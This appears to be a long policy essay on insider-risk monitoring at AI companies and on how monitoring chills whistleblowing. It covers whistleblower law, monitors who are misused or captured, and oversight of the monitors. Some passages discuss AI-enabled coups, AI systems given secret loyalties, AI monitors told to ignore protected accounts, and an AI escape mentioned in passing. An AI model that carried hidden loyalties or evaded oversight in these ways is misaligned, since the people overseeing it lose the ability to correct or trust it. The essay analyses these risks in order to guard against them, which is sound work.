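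Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches from 11 countries. After the disclosures, people searched less for terms that others had rated as likely to get them into trouble with the US government. Together, the two studies are stronger evidence of a real effect than either is alone. The effect could be weaker among AI researchers, since a reader loses little by skipping an encyclopedia article, while a researcher who believes a model is dangerous has a strong reason to speak. But it could also be stronger, because the researcher's employer knows who is speaking.

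The China Initiative is a closer comparison because it affected scientists' careers. The US Department of Justice started it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but also used it to prosecute university scientists for failing to disclose ties to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the program in February 2022.

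In 2021 researchers at the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at US universities. About 51 percent of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of other scientists.

Yu Xie and colleagues analyzed a second survey, which 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent answered between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, though some of them may still have applied. An advocacy group distributed the survey and participation was voluntary, so the most worried scientists may have been the most likely to reply.

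In 2024 Ruixue Jia and colleagues used publication records to compare US life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers' foreign ties in 2018, the output of scientists with colleagues in China fell relative to that of the others. Fear is a likely cause, but losing a partner in China would also reduce a laboratory's output. The study measured the effects of investigations and prosecutions, not of monitoring software. An AI company that only recorded its staff's activity, and rarely punished anyone, might cause less fear.

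### Avoiding mental-health care

The Defense Department rarely denies or revokes a security clearance on psychological grounds alone, but applicants have to answer questions about their mental health, and many people believe that seeing a therapist will disqualify them. From 2012 to 2020, the department made about 5.4 million clearance decisions, of which roughly 97,000 involved psychological issues. It denied or revoked 62 clearances on those grounds alone, or about one in 87,000 of all decisions and one in 1,560 of those involving such issues.

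The figures leave out several things that people reasonably fear, including cases in which a psychological problem was one reason among several, and applications abandoned or postings lost during a long review. They also cannot include anyone who avoided treatment to have nothing to declare.

In a 2018 Defense Department survey, about a third of active-duty service members said that seeking mental-health care would damage a person's military career. In 2004, Charles Hoge and colleagues published a survey of soldiers and Marines who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. Among those whose answers suggested a mental disorder, half thought that getting help would harm their careers, and only 23 to 40 percent had sought it. Neither survey separates the fear of losing a clearance from the fear of looking weak to a commander, so the results can't be attributed to vetting alone.

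Airline and private pilots are a useful comparison because they can lose the medical certificate they need to fly. In 2022 William Hoffman and colleagues reported that 56 percent of 3,765 US pilots had avoided some form of health care for fear of losing their certificate. The pilots volunteered for the survey, so the true share may be lower.

People who handle nuclear weapons have more reason to worry than most clearance holders. The Personnel Reliability Program appears, from its own figures, to have removed roughly 0.6 percent of its members in 1990 for unreliable mental, physical or character traits, hundreds of times the rate at which the Defense Department rejected clearances on psychological grounds alone. Temporary suspensions were far more common, and even a dental filling could lead to one. There is little public research on how often these crews avoided psychological care as a result.

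Publishing reassuring statistics may help most clearance holders, whose fears are exaggerated, but it would do little for a missile technician who expects a real suspension. A commander could promise the technician other work at the same pay during treatment. If people hide depression or heavy drinking, the commander knows less about them than before, and those who go untreated may become more dangerous.

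### When monitoring silences warnings

People with access to an AI company's models are usually the first to see harm the company might cause. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Executives may ignore such warnings, but they can't act on them at all if employees are too afraid to give them.

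The loss of safety reports can be large compared with what monitoring gains. Suppose staff file 100 safety reports a year and three of them reveal a serious danger. If monitoring deters staff from filing a fifth of these reports at random, the company misses an average of three serious dangers every five years. To be worth having, the monitoring would have to prevent at least that much harm by insiders. In practice, it would deter reports that accuse senior executives more than others, because staff have the most to fear from filing them.

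Silence also makes harmful insiders harder to catch, because other people, rather than software, often exposed past spies. An engineer who has learned to keep quiet about executives may also keep quiet about a colleague who acts suspiciously.

There are still serious arguments for strict confidentiality. OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a conference room the day before it dismissed the three researchers, so its worries about spying had some basis. If every employee could decide which secrets to share with outsiders, the company could not promise to protect any information, including what its auditors or partners give it in confidence. Employees may also be wrong about which details are harmless. And if the company never enforces a rule, the rule burdens only the employees who are careful enough to follow it.

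This is a good argument for enforceable rules, but not for vague ones. A company could tell staff which apps they may use with auditors, who can approve an exception and what the penalties are. After dismissing an employee, it could give them written reasons and let someone outside the security team review the evidence, without publishing the secret. Korbak and colleagues themselves ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would also make OpenAI's dismissals easier to defend.

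In aviation, a confidential reporting system helps protect people who admit mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected safety reports from pilots and air traffic controllers on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The system has received well over a million reports. It works partly because NASA can't punish anyone. An AI company's security team lacks that independence when it receives a complaint about the company.

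### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main state law written for AI whistleblowers. It forbids AI developers to retaliate against employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a "catastrophic" risk. A risk is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

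If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This helps employees substantially, because employers can nearly always offer another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies.

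SB 53 may not protect a contractor, or an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety. It covers reports to authorities and managers, but not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak's messages to Greenblatt would probably not be protected even if they concerned a catastrophic risk, although an internal warning about the same risk might be.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which prohibits employers from leaving decisions on discipline and dismissal to AI alone. He had vetoed this restriction the year before. The act would not protect a whistleblower dismissed by a human manager.

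Congress has been considering wider protection for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. An employee who foresaw an escape like the one at Hugging Face could then warn the government without having to find a law it would break. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time including contractors. A draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau and colleagues report.

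Employees of defense contractors already have some federal protection for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A bipartisan bill to expand the rules for contractors reached the House floor on November 30, 2026. The House postponed it after an objection that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

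None of these measures clearly prohibits an employer from searching for the person who made a report. SB 53 and Grassley's bill forbid retaliation, and a court might treat a search aimed at a whistleblower as retaliation. But the employee would first have to discover the search, and the employer could describe it as an ordinary leak inquiry.

The EU's whistleblower directive requires organizations to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, along with any information that could reveal it, and the AI Act extends the directive to reports about breaches of that Act. In Britain, financial regulators fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior banker he had recruited. The attempt was enough for a penalty even though the bank's security team failed to find the author. But Staley kept his job,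 and the regulators relied on conduct rules for bankers that don't apply to AI companies.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to offer employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But if a company's monitoring software takes screenshots or records which pages each person visits, the company has a record of who filled in a reporting form on a work laptop. To keep reports anonymous, the company would have to exclude the reporting page from monitoring, or hire an outside firm to receive reports from employees' own phones, and then convince its staff that it had done so.

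## How monitors are misused or captured

Anyone who can read a company's monitoring records can also misuse them. Monitors may spy for private reasons, help the people they should be watching, serve a leader against critics, or widen their task beyond its original purpose. Each failure needs its own remedy. For example, an appeal helps someone whom a monitor has falsely accused, but it doesn't expose a monitor who overlooks misconduct, because the person being protected has no reason to appeal.

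### Spying on partners

The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013), the agency's internal watchdog, told a senator about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused systems for intercepting communications. At least seven involved a current or former partner. One woman, who suspected her husband of infidelity, targeted a foreign number she had found in his phone and ended up collecting his calls. A serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and said he had wanted to practice.

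Reviews of search logs uncovered four of the cases, including the serviceman's, which took four days to find. Five others came to light when employees took polygraph tests or reported themselves, sometimes years later. Another employee had been listening to women's calls for about five years when one woman became suspicious and told a colleague.

Seven of the 12 people caught spying retired or resigned before the NSA disciplined them. At least six cases went to the Justice Department, and none appears to have led to charges, according to CNN's *NSA*. These cases can't show how common such spying was, because they include only people who were caught. The systems they misused collected foreign intelligence and were not built to monitor staff. The temptation may be greater for insider-risk investigators, who can read the messages of people they know personally.

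### A spy among the spy hunters

Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, is an extreme example of a monitor colluding with the people he was supposed to watch. He spent most of his career working against Soviet intelligence, and his job helped him spy, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). He managed a counterintelligence database in New York, and later sought a post in the Soviet analysis unit because it offered such broad access to secrets.

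Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, worked at the State Department from 1995 with a computer connected to the FBI's case files. He often searched them for his own name and address to find out whether he was under investigation. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation of wrongdoing, and nobody had accused him. An NSA employee also searched for his own name, to see whether anyone was discussing his travel. An alert for such searches would be easy to set up, though it would also catch some people who were merely curious. It should go to an office that the searcher cannot influence.

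Hanssen's technical skill gave him plausible excuses. In the early 1990s he broke into colleagues' computers, then reported the break-ins as a security flaw he had discovered, and nobody questioned it. When specialists later found that he had tried to install password-breaking software, he said he needed it to connect a color printer. Neither his personnel file nor his security file mentioned the incident. The FBI meanwhile spent years investigating an innocent CIA employee.

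The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) reports that the inspector general's review made 21 recommendations. The FBI also created a force of full-time security officers under a new chief security officer, according to Route Fifty's *FBI shakes up security in wake of IG report on spy* (2003). These officers may be less willing to accept a story like the one about the printer, but they still work for the organization they monitor.

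### Monitoring an agency's critics

In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration put monitoring software on the computers of scientists who had complained to Congress that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The software took screenshots, recorded keystrokes and captured messages to congressional staff, lawyers and journalists. The New York Times reported in 2012 that an inquiry into a possible leak of confidential business information had grown into an effort to counter the agency's critics. Officials had listed 21 people, including journalists and outside researchers, who they thought were working together to spread damaging claims.

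The agency said it was looking for leaks of trade secrets. A government inspector general later found that its concern about leaks was reasonable, but that it had not properly considered the legal limits before it began monitoring. The case predates compulsory insider-threat programs, but the software collected much the same records as those programs do.

Monitoring can also reveal whistleblowers' identities to investigators who weren't looking for them. In 2014 the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies told Congress that routine counterintelligence monitoring at the CIA had picked up emails from congressional staff about whistleblower complaints.

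It is often hard to tell from outside whether a leader is misusing an investigation, as with OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

### From threats to activism

In September 2026 Boguslaw, a reporter for The American Prospect, described how Anthropic's security staff monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. The evidence came from job adverts, press reports and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. Once, a monitoring service gave the company an hour's warning that organizers had moved a protest forward, and staff took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Anthropic also keeps records on "persons of interest" and reports some people to the police.

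Much of this is ordinary protection. Few people would object to a company changing an executive's route, or calling the police about a man who told its chatbot that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking. An advert for an intelligence specialist is stronger evidence that the task has widened, because it lists "activism" among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. Anthropic did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

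The article is about outsiders and does not say that Anthropic uses these records against its staff. But an employee who attends a protest could appear in them, so a company would need a rule on whether its insider-risk investigators may see that entry.

A unit at the US Commerce Department went far beyond its job of protecting officials and assessing threats. It opened investigations into department employees, many of them of Chinese descent, and looked into people who had criticized the census online. The department closed the unit in 2021 after a review found that it lacked adequate legal authority for its criminal investigations.

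### The price of an honest report

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the economist Jean Tirole modeled collusion between monitors and the people they watch. In his model, a "principal" hires a "supervisor" to report on an "agent" whose work the principal cannot observe. At an AI company, these might be the board, the security office and an engineer.

A fixed salary is enough to keep the supervisor honest if the supervisor and agent cannot make secret deals, because lying brings the supervisor no gain. If they can make such deals, both may do better by hiding bad news and sharing the benefit. In Tirole's simplest example, an inspector checks a sample of a worker's parts for faults, and the principal has no other information about the parts' quality. If the inspector and worker can make secret deals, the inspector's reports become worthless and the principal is better off not hiring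 an inspector.

Tirole expects most secret payments to be favors, not cash. An engineer might help an investigator's friend get a job, for example. A simple calculation gives the reward needed to compete with such an offer. Let *D* be what a report would cost the engineer, who will give up anything up to that amount to prevent it. Let *k* be the fraction of the bribe's value that reaches the investigator, since favors are awkward to deliver and risky to accept. Honesty then pays if:

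reward for reporting ≥ *kD*

If a report would cost an engineer $100,000, the engineer might offer the investigator favors worth up to that amount to stay quiet. When the investigator receives only a fraction *k* of that value, the reward for reporting must be at least *k* times $100,000. That is $50,000 if *k* is 0.5 and $10,000 if *k* is 0.1, so making favors harder to exchange reduces the reward needed. Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier, which is a reason to rotate investigators or bring in outsiders, though a newcomer knows less about what is normal for a team.

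A company could also reduce *D* by punishing minor breaches more mildly, although that might weaken deterrence. The calculation covers only a monitor who hides real evidence. A $50,000 reward would also tempt investigators to exaggerate weak evidence, which is dangerous when most flagged people are innocent. The company should pay only after someone independent has confirmed the case.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds another kind of deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. This leaves no false report for an auditor to discover, so to catch it the company has to check whether the supervisor carried out the required searches.

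The calculation fails when the person being watched controls the monitor's pay and career. A chief executive could offer an investigator a promotion worth $200,000 at the company's expense, so *D* no longer limits the size of the bribe. The executive can also punish the investigator for reporting. If reporting carries a 50 percent chance of dismissal, and dismissal would cost the investigator $300,000, the expected loss is $150,000. The reward for reporting would then have to be at least $350,000 to make up for the lost promotion and the risk of dismissal. Even a reward that large would not work if the chief executive had to approve it.

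### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on making monitors independent comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors often charged less than the required measurements would have cost, so some were probably inventing their readings.

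Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample contained 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half into the new system at random and left the others in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
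- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the average cost of an honest audit. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks received more money. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

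The old system was badly corrupted. Its auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit on particles in boiler smoke, but 59 percent of the back-checks at such plants were over the limit. Many false readings fell just below it, where they would look acceptable without seeming too good:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
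| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from hiring more honest firms.

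Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old system (95 percent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit did not clearly rise, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters.

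Those plants had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better information seems to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it.

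Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not introduce them at random. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

An outside body could assign auditors to an AI company's insider-risk office, pay them a flat fee from a common fund, and have a second team re-examine a sample of closed cases. The flat fee would remove the incentive to please the executives who would otherwise hire them, without rewarding auditors for finding someone guilty.

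The back-checks would be harder to copy because no instrument measures loyalty, whereas a college could measure the same chimney again ten days later. Wrongly closed cases may also be very rare, while more than 40 percent of true pollution readings in the old system broke the limit. If an office closes 500 cases and one of them should have led to action, a 20 percent sample has only a one in five chance of including it. Planted cases would give the auditors more to measure. Outside auditors would also need access to sensitive files, so someone would have to monitor them too.

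### Leaders as insiders

AI companies have published little about whether they monitor their senior executives, who may be able to do more harm than any engineer. A chief executive may be able to order someone else to copy a model's weights, and the order could look like ordinary business. Software that scores unusual behavior is also unreliable for executives, because their work varies so much and their assistants may use the same accounts.

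A company has to decide in advance who can stop an investigation of a leader. It could send these investigations to independent directors and require a second director to agree in writing before anyone suspends one. Investigators could start by preserving the logs while leaving the leader's access in place, since blocking access over a false alarm could leave the company without its leader in an emergency.

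Investigations of an organization's leaders can also be abused. In 2005 and 2006 Hewlett-Packard's chair, Patricia Dunn, had investigators look for the source of leaks from the board. The investigators impersonated directors and journalists to obtain their phone records. The inquiry identified a director who had spoken to the press, but Dunn resigned and the company paid $14.5 million to settle a case brought by California. Independent directors need rules on acceptable methods as well as the power to investigate.

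In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a much more serious danger, that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. AI systems that replaced those people might obey a few leaders. Someone who controlled an AI's development could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone while favoring one person or group.

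AI monitors could make such a plot harder. They could check leaders' instructions as closely as everyone else's, and send alerts to several institutions at once so that no single person could suppress them. No one could bribe the monitors with a promotion. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and the same audits could cover monitors.

An AI monitor could strengthen a small group that controlled its instructions. The group could instruct it to flag critics in every department and ignore a few protected accounts. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989 to watch a country of around 16 million, and many more people informed for it. An AI monitor could read far more messages with far fewer staff, leaving fewer people who might object or leak what was happening.

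Ordinary tests might not reveal such an exemption. If a monitor ignores one account out of 5,000 and auditors plant test cases in 50 accounts chosen at random, they have a 1 percent chance of testing the protected one. To find it reliably, they would have to test the leaders' own accounts and check that the version they tested was the one in use. No one has documented a coup of this kind, so the argument depends on what future systems might do. But the FDA case shows that an institution can use even ordinary software against its critics. Whether AI monitors restrain leaders or protect them will depend largely on who can change the monitors' instructions and who learns of the change.

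### Oversight of the monitors

The Hanssen and NSA cases show why someone needs to review the logs of investigators' searches. Reviewers should check a random sample of searches as well as those that prompt a complaint, because people seldom know they are being watched. Requiring two offices to agree before revealing a name also helps, unless they collude, as pairs have done in laboratory experiments.

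A separate reporting line can keep a leader from controlling the monitor's career. The head of insider risk could report to a committee of independent directors, who would set the head's pay and approve any dismissal. This protects much less if the chief executive chooses the directors. Security staff also need to work with managers every day, so a fully separate office may learn about problems later.

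The US government's main outside check on an agency is its inspector general, who audits it from within but can report to Congress. The law published by GovInfo lets the Defense Department's inspector general open any audit or investigation they consider appropriate. But it also lets the defense secretary block one that touches on matters such as intelligence if this is necessary for national security. Congress must then be told, which at least makes it harder to stop an investigation quietly.

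The president can also remove an inspector general, but must give Congress detailed reasons at least 30 days beforehand, under an amendment published by GovInfo. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector general who can be dismissed this way has some of the same reasons to be cautious as a company investigator.

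In a law of December 22, 2023, Congress also removed the requirement that each agency's inspector general review, at least once, the "effectiveness and fairness" of the agency's enhanced personnel security program, which includes continuous vetting. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Enhanced personnel security programs* record the change.

The repeal ended this law's requirement that inspectors general conduct such reviews, but they kept their general power to investigate. Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems* therefore goes too far in describing the change as "disallowing" the reviews. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general still examined the department's vetting program in 2024, but cited the repeal as one reason for evaluating progress in setting it up. Inspectors may still choose to study fairness, but they have many other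 subjects to audit.

AI companies can invite outside testers, as OpenAI did with METR, which found gaps in the company's agent monitoring. But a company that chooses its own testers can decline to invite critical ones back, much as Gujarat's plants could choose lenient auditors. A regulator or an industry fund could assign the testers instead, if enough qualified people were allowed to see the systems.

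An accused employee can use an appeal to correct a mistake or expose a grudge. The appeals panel should not report to anyone involved in the case, and it needs to see the evidence, including any that is too sensitive to show the employee. Appeals cannot uncover a case that a monitor dropped to help a friend, so an outside inspector also has to examine investigations that ended without action.

An inspector can look for signs of capture in whom the monitors choose to investigate. Suppose that 10 percent of a company's staff signed a letter criticizing its chief executive, and that eight of the next 20 investigations concern people who signed. If signing made no difference, the inspector would expect about two, and eight or more would occur by chance only about once in 2,400. The critics might have broken more rules, for instance by talking to journalists, so the inspector would need to read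 the files and check whether investigators had ignored the same conduct by the chief executive's supporters.
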